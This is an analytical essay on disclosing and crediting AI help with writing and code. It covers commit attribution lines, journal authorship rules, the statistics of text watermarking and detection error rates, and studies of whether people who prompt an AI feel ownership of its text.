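Whatever the law requires, the moral duty to disclose AI use is strongest in assessed coursework. The teacher relies on the wording as evidence of the student's ability, and the grade ranks the student against classmates who may have done all the writing themselves. Directing the AI well doesn't remove the duty unless the teacher has set that as the task. How much help a student must mention depends on what the teacher is assessing. Copy-editing hardly matters in a physics report, but it matters in a French composition, where grammar may count for half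 the grade.

Personal letters also create a strong duty to disclose AI help, even though the recipient isn't testing the writer. Condolence letters mostly express the same thoughts, and much of what comforts a friend is that somebody sat down and struggled to find the words. A note crediting Claude would be honest but would spoil the letter, so in practice the duty is a reason to write the letter oneself, even if it comes out clumsy. Someone writing in a second language has a better excuse for using AI, and the friend would probably be touched to hear that they had wanted to get it right.

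Scholarly papers fall in between. Readers mainly rely on the findings, so a researcher who asks Claude for fluent English has not misled them about anything important. But readers cannot tell from fluent English whether Claude polished the argument or supplied it, and the researcher can tell them in one line. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, describes such disclosure as best practice and adds that authors are rapidly losing the choice as AI tools begin to disclose their own use.

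The duty to tell readers is weak for manuals and routine business text, because people don't read them to get to know the author. Much the same goes for the documents Richard Echols prepared for businesses, unless the client had asked about AI, and for the press releases Axios was concerned about, which readers already assume several people worked on. Whoever issues these texts still has to make sure they are accurate. The duty is also weak for the manager's memo, since the staff mainly want to know who will cover Fridays. If the manager were using the memo to lay some of them off, it would be much closer to a personal letter, and they would have good reason to mind that the manager had left the wording to Claude.

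## The case for credit that says who did what

A writer who agrees that readers should know about the AI still has to decide what to tell them. On the support-desk memo, the note "written with AI" would be true but not much use, because it would also be true if Claude had proposed the four-day week. The manager could instead write, "I chose the change, the start date and the Friday rota. Claude wrote the text, and I checked it." This note is only nineteen words long, and it tells staff who object to the plan that the manager made it.

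People who favour this kind of credit can agree with Chris Best that readers have a claim to know, and with the Reddit user that directing an AI is real work. But they think a yes-or-no mark is too coarse to inform readers or to credit that work, and they want people to state what each party did. Writers, programmers and researchers have all tried this, with mixed success.

### Treating AI like a quotation

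The software company iA has built this kind of credit into its writing app, iA Writer, which displays human and AI passages differently. The company's essay against watermarks, *Nothing to Hide* (6 November 2026), ends with the advice to "Treat AI like a quote". iA wants writers to show exactly which passages they generated with AI, not just say that AI helped.

In the first version of the feature, from late 2023, writers had to mark AI text themselves. According to Digital Trends, they had to paste text from ChatGPT with a special command. The app turned that text grey, and any words the writer changed went black. iA later replaced the grey with brighter colours because writers could easily overlook it and it did not prompt them to think for themselves. The app now automatically marks text from Apple's built-in AI, and it can show what an AI agent has added or deleted. iA keeps the record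 on the writer's own device.

The comparison with quotation suits a pasted paragraph, which has clear edges and a known source, better than it suits an edited text. If a writer kept Claude's argument but replaced every sentence, the 2023 version would have shown the whole passage in black, as the writer's own, even though the usual rules of quotation require a citation for a paraphrased argument. A quotation also normally credits its source with the thought as well as the words, so if a researcher asked Claude to put their findings into fluent English, quoting Claude throughout the paper would give it credit for the findings.

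iA also has something to sell. The essay closes with download buttons and a free trial, and any reader it persuades to track AI text passage by passage is a likely customer. The advice doesn't depend on the product, though. Anyone can list Claude's paragraphs in a footnote.

Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, offers a record meant for teachers. A sample report in the instructor's guide from Grammarly (2025) marks a passage as AI-generated, names ChatGPT as the source, and counts 51 words added and none changed. With this record, the teacher doesn't have to rely on the student's memory. iA objects to editors that track people in order to punish them. Both iA's program and Grammarly's miss the case where a student reads ChatGPT's argument and types it out in other words, because the student hasn't pasted anything.

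### Claude's line in the commit

Programmers were arguing about credit well before the watermark. Git, which most of them use to save changes, records one author for each commit, and people credit anyone else in lines at the end of the commit message. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" there and a "Generated with Claude Code" footer to pull requests, in which a programmer asks a project to accept a change. Velazquez (2026) explains in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* that a few lines in a settings file remove both, so the credit was already optional for customers who could not opt out of the watermark.

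Some people think the default line gives Claude too little credit. In *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, Tietze (2025) points out that the line leaves the user as the author and Claude as a co-author. Yet people who let Claude write the commit message often do so because they need it to summarise changes they did not come up with. Tietze advises them to "be honest and let Claude Code be the author".

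Kmleon, the Slashdot reader whose work Claude had claimed, had the reverse complaint. Kmleon found the false credits only by setting up scanners for them, and most seemed to date from the previous few weeks.

Microsoft made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits, including some by developers who had not used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119 after complaints. By then the line had reached a project at 3GPP, the body behind the mobile phone standards, and 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove it. Removing the line is troublesome because rewording an old commit message in Git changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit built on it.

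Nobody had asked these developers what the AI did. The presence or absence of an attribution line is not reliable evidence of that, since a program can easily add a false line and a person can just as easily leave out a true one.

### What "co-author" implies and "assisted by" does not

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, have argued over the wording of such credits in unusual detail. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) traces the debate to a June 2025 conference talk by kernel developer Sasha Levin. Levin had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a patch, a proposed change to the code. Even the maintainer who had accepted the patch was surprised that an LLM had generated it.

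The next month Levin (2025), in *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, proposed that AI tools identify themselves with a "Co-developed-by" line. In the demonstration, Claude changed "dont" to "don't" in a documentation file, and the proposed line would have credited it as a co-developer for that correction.

The proposal also clashed with an existing rule. The kernel's documentation uses "Co-developed-by" to mark authorship and requires the co-author's own "Signed-off-by" line directly after it. A developer who signs off certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Levin had told Claude never to sign off, because that is a legal act, so the patch would have named a co-author without the required certification.

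Two other developers, David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested "Assisted-by", and the Linux kernel adopted it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document reserves the sign-off for humans and makes the person who submits a patch fully responsible for it. Calling someone a co-author implies that they share in the authorship and that there is a second person to ask when the code breaks. "Assisted-by" implies neither, but it does suggest that the human did most of the work, which gives too much credit to a developer who let Claude design and write the whole patch. A third proposal, "Generated-by", would have been fairer in that case but would have overstated the AI's role in the apostrophe change.

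At first the kernel's line also had to name the model. In July 2026 the maintainer Christian Brauner complained in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that this had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether. Corbet recalled that naming models was meant to help developers trace the affected code if a court ruled against a particular model or if that model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet did not know whether the names would ever prove useful for either purpose. The kernel project cut the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", which is close to the yes-or-no mark that supporters of detailed credit dislike.

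Hildenbrand welcomed the shorter line but thought it far more relevant to know how much the LLM had done. Hildenbrand's sample tags ranged from translating the commit message, to writing tests and tidying the logic, to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Hildenbrand thought no tag would help when a developer tells an LLM exactly what to do and would have typed the same thing anyway, and compared crediting the LLM in that case to crediting the text editor.

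This is a better defence of "Claude was just the tool" than the one on Reddit because it treats the AI as a tool only to the extent that the person would have produced the same result without it. A developer who dictates a three-line fix meets that condition. The neighbour who typed one sentence about a footbridge does not, and the neighbour who spent the afternoon on the letter meets it only for the last sentence.

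Ryabitsev found that an AI agent could easily learn to add its roles to the line, as in "[design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means writing the code. These roles would distinguish the idea for a change from its wording, which "LLM" alone does not. Corbet's July patch left the roles out, and the kernel's instructions still don't ask for them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, only wanted to know whether someone had used an LLM, and said the line was already useful for many patches. A reviewer with a long queue may only need a hint about which patches to read slowly.

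By contrast, Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers, banned even "assisted-by" lines. Cosgrove (2026), in *Updates to the AI usage policy*, explained in April that contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request description. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) gives a model sentence: "This PR was written in part with the assistance of generative AI". The project rejects AI co-authors because an AI cannot sign the licence agreement that every contributor must accept. It rejects "assisted-by" lines because a company could use them to advertise that Kubernetes endorses its product.

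One participant, Brendan Burns, replied that the project already let Dependabot, a program that updates software components, through the licence check. Benjamin Elder, speaking personally, presumed that this was because its updates are mechanical and involve no creative work. If so, Kubernetes rejects Copilot partly because it contributes more than Dependabot does. A missing co-author line in Kubernetes therefore doesn't show that the AI contributed little.

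### Journals and the duty to answer

Academic publishers had to decide in early 2023 whether an AI tool could be an author, after a few papers had listed ChatGPT as one. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, opposed this in *Authorship and AI tools* (2023), and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a similar rule to its *Recommendations* that year. COPE's reasons, which resemble those of the programmers, are that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

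Both bodies nevertheless require authors to disclose what they used AI for. Under the ICMJE's rules, help with writing goes in the acknowledgements and help with data, analysis or figures goes in the methods section, so readers can learn something about the AI's role from where the disclosure appears.

For human authors the ICMJE sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to its data or their analysis;
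2. drafting the paper or revising it critically;
3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to answer for the work.

Under these rules, an author need not have drafted anything, since critical revision is enough. Writing help alone doesn't qualify anyone as an author, even a human. A researcher who has Claude write up their own findings and then carefully revises the draft is therefore the author, and Claude gets the same acknowledgement a professional medical writer would.

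This is probably the best official support the users who cancelled could cite, though it comes from scholarly publishing, where the findings matter most. It doesn't help anyone who also wants to avoid mentioning Claude, because the same rules require the researcher to mention it.

Accountability doesn't fully explain who counts as an author, since journals will list a researcher who died before publication and can no longer answer for the work. But that researcher could be held accountable while doing the work, and the surviving authors can still answer questions. If Claude were a paper's only author, readers would have nobody to ask.

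### A paper whose main ideas came from an AI

Suppose three computer scientists publish a faster algorithm for planning delivery routes, with a proof that it works. They state in the paper that an AI model came up with the main ideas and that they checked, simplified and clarified the proof.

Set beside the manager's memo, their statement divides the work almost the other way round:

| Part of the work | Route-planning paper | Support-desk memo |
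|---|---|---|
| Main ideas | The AI model | The manager |
| Wording | Not fully stated; the authors simplified and clarified | Claude, except for one date |
| Checking | The three authors | The manager |
| Answering for the result | The three authors | The manager |

The label "made with AI" would fit both documents without showing the most important difference between them. The authors' statement is also incomplete because it doesn't specify who wrote which sentences. Many journals already ask human authors for a more detailed breakdown of their contributions under a scheme called CRediT, which lists 14 roles, including separate ones for conceiving the work, checking the results, writing the first draft and revising it.

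If the main ideas were the AI's, the kernel debate suggests that the three people could still qualify as authors by being able to explain and answer for the work. Corbet quotes the developer Al Viro, who wanted every patch, whatever its origin, to have somebody behind it who was "able to handle active questioning" about it. Another developer, Steve Rostedt, suggested that a sign-off should also mean that the person understands the code and can fix problems with it. Kubernetes requires contributors to answer reviewers' questions about AI-assisted code without using AI, and it closes the pull request of anyone who cannot explain a change.

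This kind of questioning tests whether someone can answer for the work, which a signature alone doesn't show. People who checked and simplified a proof should pass easily, but someone who only half-read a chatbot's proof before submitting it would struggle. The first neighbour would have much the same trouble if a councillor rang to ask about the firm date in the footbridge letter.

It can't establish who found the result, because a good lecturer can explain a theorem that somebody else proved. Readers still need the authors' own statement for that.

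### Honesty and memory

The main objection to self-declared credit is that it depends on people telling the truth and remembering it. Brauner observed that most kernel contributors outside the core group don't disclose their use of AI. Jeff Layton proposed in July 2026 to abolish the "Assisted-by" line, partly because inconsistent disclosure made the data unreliable. At least one maintainer had been deleting the lines before accepting patches. Hildenbrand concluded that readers can't tell from a missing line whether someone used an LLM, or from a line that is there how they used it. Hildenbrand also noted that "nobody does that" when it comes to stating the degree of help.

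Some of this may be the fault of the rules. The kernel's documentation says only that contributions "should" carry the line, and a developer who doubts its purpose has little reason to add it. Stricter rules might not help much. In 2025 Mark Brown, another kernel developer, expected people to use these tools without saying so whatever the project decided, and he saw this as a reason to encourage openness. But the people with the most to hide will still disclose the least. Contributors are least likely to write a tag like Hildenbrand's last sample, in which the writer admits to being clueless, even though reviewers would most like to see it.

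Honest people also lose track of what they typed and what they pasted, and iA gives this as the reason to mark passages during the writing. After twenty rounds on the footbridge letter, the second neighbour might well remember dictating a phrase that Claude had suggested. Colours in an editor or a saved chat history would show who came up with the phrase, if the neighbour had kept them.

A watermark's great advantage over a written credit is that it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or memory. People who favour detailed credit reply that a watermark registers only the model's choice of words, not ideas or decisions. If the three computer scientists rewrote every line of the AI's proof, no watermark would survive to show where the ideas came from.

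This reply is right about what an automatic mark leaves out, but it doesn't make people's own statements any more reliable. A mark can at least catch some false statements. It could expose a student who had Claude write an essay and claims to have written every sentence, though not one who got the whole argument from Claude and wrote the sentences without help.

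## What a text watermark can show about who wrote a text

A watermark leaves a measurable pattern in a text's words, so it can expose a false claim about who worded the text. The strength of the pattern depends mostly on how many words the model was free to choose.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the probabilities might be 72% for "overcast" and 28% for "grey". The watermark changes how the software makes the random pick without changing the probabilities.

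In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to watermark AI text. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token. Aaronson suggested replacing them with numbers that only look random, which anyone with a secret key can recompute from the preceding words. These numbers give each possible token a score, and the software favours tokens with high scores. Someone with the key can later add up the scores in a text and check whether the total is suspiciously high. OpenAI's Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, which seemed to need only a few hundred tokens to detect the watermark.

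Google DeepMind developed the idea into SynthID-Text, the method that Anthropic adapted for Claude. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published it in the journal *Nature*. It works like this:

1. The model calculates the odds for the next token as usual.
2. Software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. The seed gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. Without the key, these scores look like coin flips.
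3. The software draws candidates according to the model's odds, so a likely token can enter several times. A three-round tournament has eight entrants.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners meet again with new scores until one is left, and that token goes into the text.
5. To test a text, the detector recomputes the scores from the key and the text's own words, and averages them. Ordinary writing averages about 0.5, since its author knew nothing of the scores. Watermarked text averages more, because tokens with 1s tend to win.

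Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running them all would take more than a billion entrants per token, but a formula gives the same result directly.

Todd Carpenter, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, found it hard to see how quality could stay the same if the technique prefers one word to another. It does prefer one in any given sentence, but "grey" is as likely as "overcast" to score 1, and the scores change with the four preceding tokens. Over many sentences, each word therefore still appears as often as the model's probabilities predict. Dathathri and colleagues proved this for tournaments with two candidates per match. They also found a small drawback in that answers to the same question vary somewhat less.

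### A worked example

The example below is much simpler than the real system. It has one round, two sampled candidates for each word, and scores of 0 or 1.

Sometimes both candidates are the same word. That word then wins whatever its score, so the winner's score averages 0.5. If the candidates differ, the winner has a 0 only when both have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the winner's score averages 0.75. The chance of drawing the same word twice is the sum of the squared probabilities, written Σp². Putting these together gives:

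expected score per word = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − Σp²)

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for a tournament round that leads to the same result. If "overcast" has a probability of 72% and "grey" 28%, the sum of the squared probabilities (Σp²) is about 0.6 and the expected score is 0.60. If the next word is certain, Σp² is 1 and the expected score is 0.5, the same as for human writing. Anthropic's example of a certain word is "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

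The detector also has to allow for luck. For a text of T words, the usual measure is:

z = 2√T × (mean − 0.5)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the text's average exceeds what unmarked writing would produce. In a 400-word text, Σp² might average 0.6 across the words the model chose, as it would if, for instance, half of those words were certain and the other half were choices among five equally likely candidates.

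| Who chose the 400 words | Expected mean | Expected z | How often unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose all of them | 0.60 | 4 | About 1 time in 32,000 |
| The model chose half | 0.55 | 2 | About 1 time in 44 |
| The model changed ten while proofreading | 0.5025 | 0.1 | Nearly half the time |

If a detector's operators accept a false alarm on 1% of unmarked texts, the threshold is a z-score of about 2.3. They would then catch roughly 95% of the texts in the first row and a little over a third of those in the second. They would flag the proofread texts barely more often than texts no AI had touched.

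A real detector does better than this on the same text because each extra round adds evidence, though later rounds add less. Longer texts also help, but doubling z takes four times as many words. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that Anthropic has not published its exact settings, so nobody outside the company can redo the table for Claude.

### Why long instructions don't show up

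The score counts words that the model chose freely. Lecture notes from a course at MIT (2026) define the detector as a function of the key and the text, not the prompt or the model. If the manager's dictated outline and the bare request for "a memo proposing a four-day week" leave the model equally free in its wording, both memos will have the same expected score. The score therefore doesn't show that the March start and the Friday rota were the manager's ideas.

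Instructions do weaken the watermark when they fix the wording. Every explains that instructions change the odds of each word, and the watermark has to work within those odds. If a user dictates a sentence, each next word is almost certain, so the tournament has almost no alternatives to choose from. In the worked example, instructions that raised Σp² from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut z from 4 to 1, and the text would have to be 6,400 words long for z to reach 4 again.

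This is a partial answer to the users who said they had directed every detail. If they controlled the wording, the mark will be faint, but many long prompts contain few instructions about wording. The neighbour who spent an afternoon on the footbridge letter sent about 800 words, mostly about what to include and in what order. Claude chose the phrasing of everything except the last sentence, which the neighbour dictated, so the letter's mark might be nearly as strong as the one on the letter from the one-line prompt.

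A faint mark doesn't show that the user was in control. Someone who types "list the first hundred prime numbers" has contributed almost nothing, yet the prompt leaves no choice about what comes next. Dathathri and colleagues point out that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choices further. The same prompt could therefore produce a weaker mark with a better model.

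These effects make a middling score ambiguous. In the worked example, a mean of 0.55 could come from a text in which a person wrote half the words and the model chose the rest, or from one that the model wrote alone with more concentrated odds (an average Σp² of 0.8). The detector doesn't have the odds, so it can't distinguish the two cases, and a middling score doesn't show that a person wrote half the text.

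A watermark is also not much use for picking out the human parts of a text. Aaronson thought that one could, in principle, isolate the passages of a long text that probably came from the model. Every cautions that a single sentence is usually too short for a reliable result. In a long report, a detector might separate ten pages by Claude from ten by a consultant, but it could not separate their contributions to a page on which they took turns.

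Only the conversation itself would show how much direction a user gave. It would be the best evidence for the Reddit user's claim to "countless refinements," but also the most private. Aaronson considered having OpenAI store everything its model produced and look up suspect texts there, but worried that the answers might reveal how other people were using the model. A store of outputs alone would still leave out the prompts.

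### Erick Erickson's proofreading

The radio host Erick Erickson said he had "ditched Grammarly for Claude for proofreading" and complained that the text "will be watermarked that Claude did the work". Oren Etzioni quoted him in the GeekWire column and replied that Erickson could be safe, depending on how much Claude changed.

The way the watermark works supports Etzioni's view. When Claude proofreads a column, it usually generates every word again, but it is mostly copying, and the original makes almost every next word certain. Both candidates in the tournament are then Erickson's own word, which wins regardless of its score. Many corrections can't carry a pattern either, because a misspelt word normally has only one correct spelling.

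In the one-round example, Claude would have to choose about 230 of the 400 words before the expected score reached the 1% threshold. The real figure is probably lower because of the extra rounds, but ten corrections would still fall far short of it. Erickson's fear was reasonable until 14 August, when Anthropic explained how the method worked.

The complaint is stronger for a book. Accepting ten freely chosen changes in every 400 words of an 80,000-word manuscript adds up to 2,000 changes, and the expected z rises from 0.1 to 1.4. A detector with more rounds might detect the watermark at that level. The author would have written 97.5% of the words and could still, in theory, get a positive result on the whole manuscript, though probably not on any one page.

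The strength of the mark also depends on what people mean by proofreading. If Erickson lets Claude smooth the sentences as well as fix the commas, many of the words will be Claude's, and the case is closer to that of Richard Echols, who objected to a mark on revised documents. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's note to lawyers, warns that a brief Claude drafted "may carry the same type of signature" as one a lawyer wrote and sent for grammar, style, translation or proofreading. A translation or thorough restyling could well carry as strong a mark as a brief Claude drafted, but a grammar check almost certainly could not, so lawyers who avoid grammar checks for this reason are being too careful.

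### Translation, summaries and code

A watermark is the weakest evidence of who had the ideas when the text is a translation. Claude chooses every word of a translation, but the source text limits those choices, so the pattern may be weaker than in a free essay of the same length. Most sentences still have several good translations, though. If a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text will therefore probably carry a detectable mark, even though the findings are entirely the researcher's own. Carpenter thinks everyone can agree that this is an acceptable use of AI, but a detector can't distinguish it from asking Claude to make up the paper.

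A text may carry such a mark even if the law didn't require one. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*, the European Commission's guidelines exempt translation, grammar correction and source code from the marking duty. Anthropic's watermark covers more than the law requires because it applies to whatever words the model is free to choose.

Etzioni's condensed memo is closer to the disputed middle. Etzioni writes that it comes back marked "though every idea in it is yours". Each idea is the user's, but Claude chose which ones to keep, and a summary that drops the one serious objection to a plan can give a different impression from the original. The user still supplied the content but has somewhat less control over the argument than Etzioni allows.

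A short summary may also escape detection. In the worked example, a 60-word summary has an expected z of only about 1.5, even though the model chose every word. If Claude translates a long text that a person wrote and also composes a paragraph for them from scratch, the mark could be detectable in the translation but not in the paragraph.

Code generally carries less of the pattern than prose, because a program breaks if a required term is wrong. Anthropic says the watermark can still act where a choice is arbitrary, such as in comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. If Σp² in a program averaged 0.95, the one-round method would need 25,600 tokens to reach a z of 4, compared with 400 for the prose in the table.

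This should somewhat reassure Vladislav Rajtmajer, the freelance developer with the penalty clause. Claude's code-review remarks are prose and could carry a mark, but they don't enter the client's program unless someone pastes them in as comments. His translations put him at more risk, because the watermark tends to make the AI's part in them look larger than it was. A client who wants to know whether an AI wrote the code has less reason to be reassured, because the watermark tends to understate the AI's part in code. Claude could design and write a whole module and leave very little for a detector to find.

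### "Ownership or authorship"

Anthropic's disclaimer that the watermark "doesn't say anything about ownership or authorship" is clearly right if "author" means the source of the ideas or whoever has agreed to take responsibility for the text. The watermark score contains no information about either.

Anthropic understates what a watermark can show about the third sense of authorship, who chose the words. A very high score on a long text is strong evidence that Claude chose many of them. Anthropic seems to accept that wording matters, since it calls it "arguable" whether Claude's text is still AI-generated after a person has replaced every word. A student who claims to have typed every sentence of a strongly marked essay therefore has something to explain, though there could be an innocent explanation, such as that the essay quotes Claude at length.

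Critics usually reply that Anthropic's definition won't determine what other people conclude. Carpenter, who heads the standards body NISO, expects people to make snap judgments from a yes-or-no flag, just as they assume that every article in a top journal is sound and every graduate of a famous university is able. Search Engine Journal likewise predicts that clients, universities and marketplaces will ask for proof that a text is human-made before anyone has a good way to supply it, and that some will treat a positive result as conclusive.

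These were predictions, made in August when the detector was not yet available, but there is already one example of the mistake. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, Erz (2026) sets out to correct misconceptions about the subject and describes the method well. Yet Erz writes that if a text has Anthropic's pattern, "we know that it hasn't been written by a human", and that without any pattern we can be reasonably sure that a human wrote it. The first inference fails for human writing that a model has heavily edited, and the second fails for text from any model that has no watermark. Erz admits to simplifying, but if a scholar of text analysis simplifies in this direction, a busy admissions officer probably will too.

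Anthropic could make this less likely by returning the score, the length of the text and a warning about translation along with a yes or no. That would at least make the reader pause. The result still wouldn't show what the person had contributed, so an institution that cares about that would have to ask them.

### Error rates

Etzioni calls the watermark "a statistical test with a computable error rate", in contrast to the guesswork of a style detector. As of 13 August, Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate or a minimum text length. Its current help page describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive" and also gives no false-positive rate.

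The best public figures are for Google's original method. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on small open models answering everyday questions, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. In one version of the test, the detector left texts with unclear scores unclassified. It caught 95% of the watermarked texts it did classify, with the same 1% false alarm rate. These results may not carry over to Claude, which is far larger and whose word choices are probably more predictable.

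Even with a 1% false-positive rate, a large share of accusations can be false. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by Claude, with a detector that catches 95% of Claude's essays. It will flag 95 essays correctly and about nine of the other 900 by mistake, so about 9% of the accusations will be false. If Claude wrote only ten of the essays, about half the accusations would be false with the same detector. The z-score indicates how rarely unmarked text would score as high. Calculating the chance that Claude was involved also requires an estimate of how common Claude's text is among the essays.

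SynthID-Text's designers also proposed a detector trained on sample texts to estimate this chance. *TextSeal* (2026), which evaluates the method alongside a newer watermark, also gives a z-score version and warns that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. A university could reduce this risk by requiring a much higher score. At a z of 4, it would expect to wrongly flag about one human essay in 32,000 but miss about half of the fully AI-worded 400-word texts in the worked example.

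Short texts are a particular problem because they may carry no watermark. Search Engine Journal reports that the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require one on free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, and many emails, abstracts and product descriptions are shorter than that. At any length, a negative result is weak evidence that a text was written without AI, because the detector only has Claude's key and would find nothing in an essay by another company's model.

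### Who can run the test

The Code requires companies that watermark their output to provide a way to check for the watermark. Google has released the SynthID-Text method as open-source software, but it can't be used to test a text for Claude's watermark without Anthropic's key. Anthropic's detector is still in private preview, so the closest most people can get is a small web page Stellman wrote that lets readers try out the logic of detection.

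The marks could still cause harm later because, as Etzioni points out, they don't expire. An essay that a first-year student hands in this autumn will still be marked two years later, when more people may have a detector. By then the student may have lost the drafts and chat history that could show which work was the student's.

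## Whether giving instructions earns credit, in experiments

A watermark can't show how much a person directed an AI, so any credit for directing it depends on how much people value direction. Experiments can show whether people who instruct an AI feel that the result is theirs, whether they sign it as their own, and whether anyone else gives them credit for it, but they can't settle who deserves that credit. The answers can easily differ. The manager might feel that the memo was Claude's work, sign it anyway, and get all the praise from the staff.

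### Postcards from New York

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to imagine a trip to New York and publish four postcards from it on a website. They ran the experiment in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched, using OpenAI's older model GPT-3. Each participant wrote one postcard, and GPT-3 supplied the text of the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three options, and had to accept the last unchanged.

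They then rated who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". On average, they claimed the postcard they had written and assigned the other three to the AI. The chance to edit or choose made no significant difference.

Yet only six or seven of the 30 participants listed the AI as an author on each kind of AI-written postcard, and most just gave their own names. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant who opposed compulsory marking said AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". But nobody had told GPT-3 what to say on the postcards, so the experiment shows that people will sign a text they haven't directed.

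The effect shrank when the researchers changed the form. In December 2022 they gave 96 new participants a list of possible authors that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 named the AI. Perhaps people in the first experiment, who were given a blank box, hadn't realized they could credit a program. How strongly people felt the text was theirs was still only weakly related to whether they signed it, with a correlation of 0.24.

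The same 96 people also published a text they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written, and 79 credited the ghostwriter. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) describes writers in earlier studies as "far less likely" to credit an AI than a human collaborator, but here the gap was only eight people. Draxler and colleagues report this gap as highly significant, but their test statistic of 31.9 can't come from these counts, because a gap of eight gives at most 8 on the McNemar test they used.

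### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested the value of instructions more directly. They paid 31 people in the United States and Canada to produce stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three assigned nouns such as "house", "grandpa" and "mug". Participants wrote one story unaided. For each of the others, they wrote a prompt of a fixed length, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the story.

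After each story, participants answered questions about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. A second experiment with 34 other people tested even longer prompts.

| What the participant wrote | Felt ownership, first experiment | Felt ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | – |
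| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer instructions earned more credit, up to a point. A prompt of 50 to 100 words closed nearly half the gap between the three-word prompt and unaided writing, and one of 150 to 200 words closed about 60% of it. Prompts longer than that earned no additional credit, even when they were longer than the story.

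Effort doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap. In the first experiment, writing the longest prompts took 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 9.5 for a whole story, and people found it about as mentally demanding. They had mainly given up the choice of words, which suggests that instructing doesn't feel equivalent to writing. However, they could also press the button only once, so they couldn't correct anything, let alone make the Reddit user's "countless refinements".

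Of the 62 prompts that had to be at least 50 words long in the first experiment, only four consisted purely of instructions. The others included parts of the plot, and 25 of them read like unfinished stories. The study is therefore better evidence that supplying content makes a text feel like one's own than that giving instructions does.

Few people write such long prompts by choice. In a third experiment, participants who had an ordinary chat window and no minimum length wrote an average of about 35 words to prompt a story of the same length. If the earlier results carry over, most of them would have felt less than halfway to ownership. However, hardly anyone has a personal stake in a story about a house, a grandpa and a mug. A researcher asking Claude to write up years of work might feel attached to the text from the start.

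The AI's share of the wording also affects writers' sense of ownership in other kinds of writing help. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which suggesting whole paragraphs reduced that sense more than suggesting single sentences. In *Who Owns the Text?*, generic suggestions lowered ownership by 1.03 points and coaching from an AI persona lowered it by 0.85, while personalising the help restored about 0.43.

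The most relevant evidence on repeated refinement is a survey. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. People felt the work was theirs when they had led it, iterated on it or rewritten it, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Some reported strong ownership of things they could not have made without AI.

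The two neighbours with their footbridge letters fit this pattern. But the survey relies on memory, and people who are proud of a piece of work may remember having a larger part in leading it than they did.

### Students and their code

The Rands in Repose blogger did not claim to have written the code that came from Claude, and students in one experiment partly shared that view. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT for a programming task considered 44.6% of the submitted code their own, on average, compared with 80.8% for students who had worked without AI.

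Only two of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, and 11 would have named ChatGPT as co-author or primary author. They were much more willing to credit the AI than the first group of postcard writers, perhaps because the researchers asked them about it directly.

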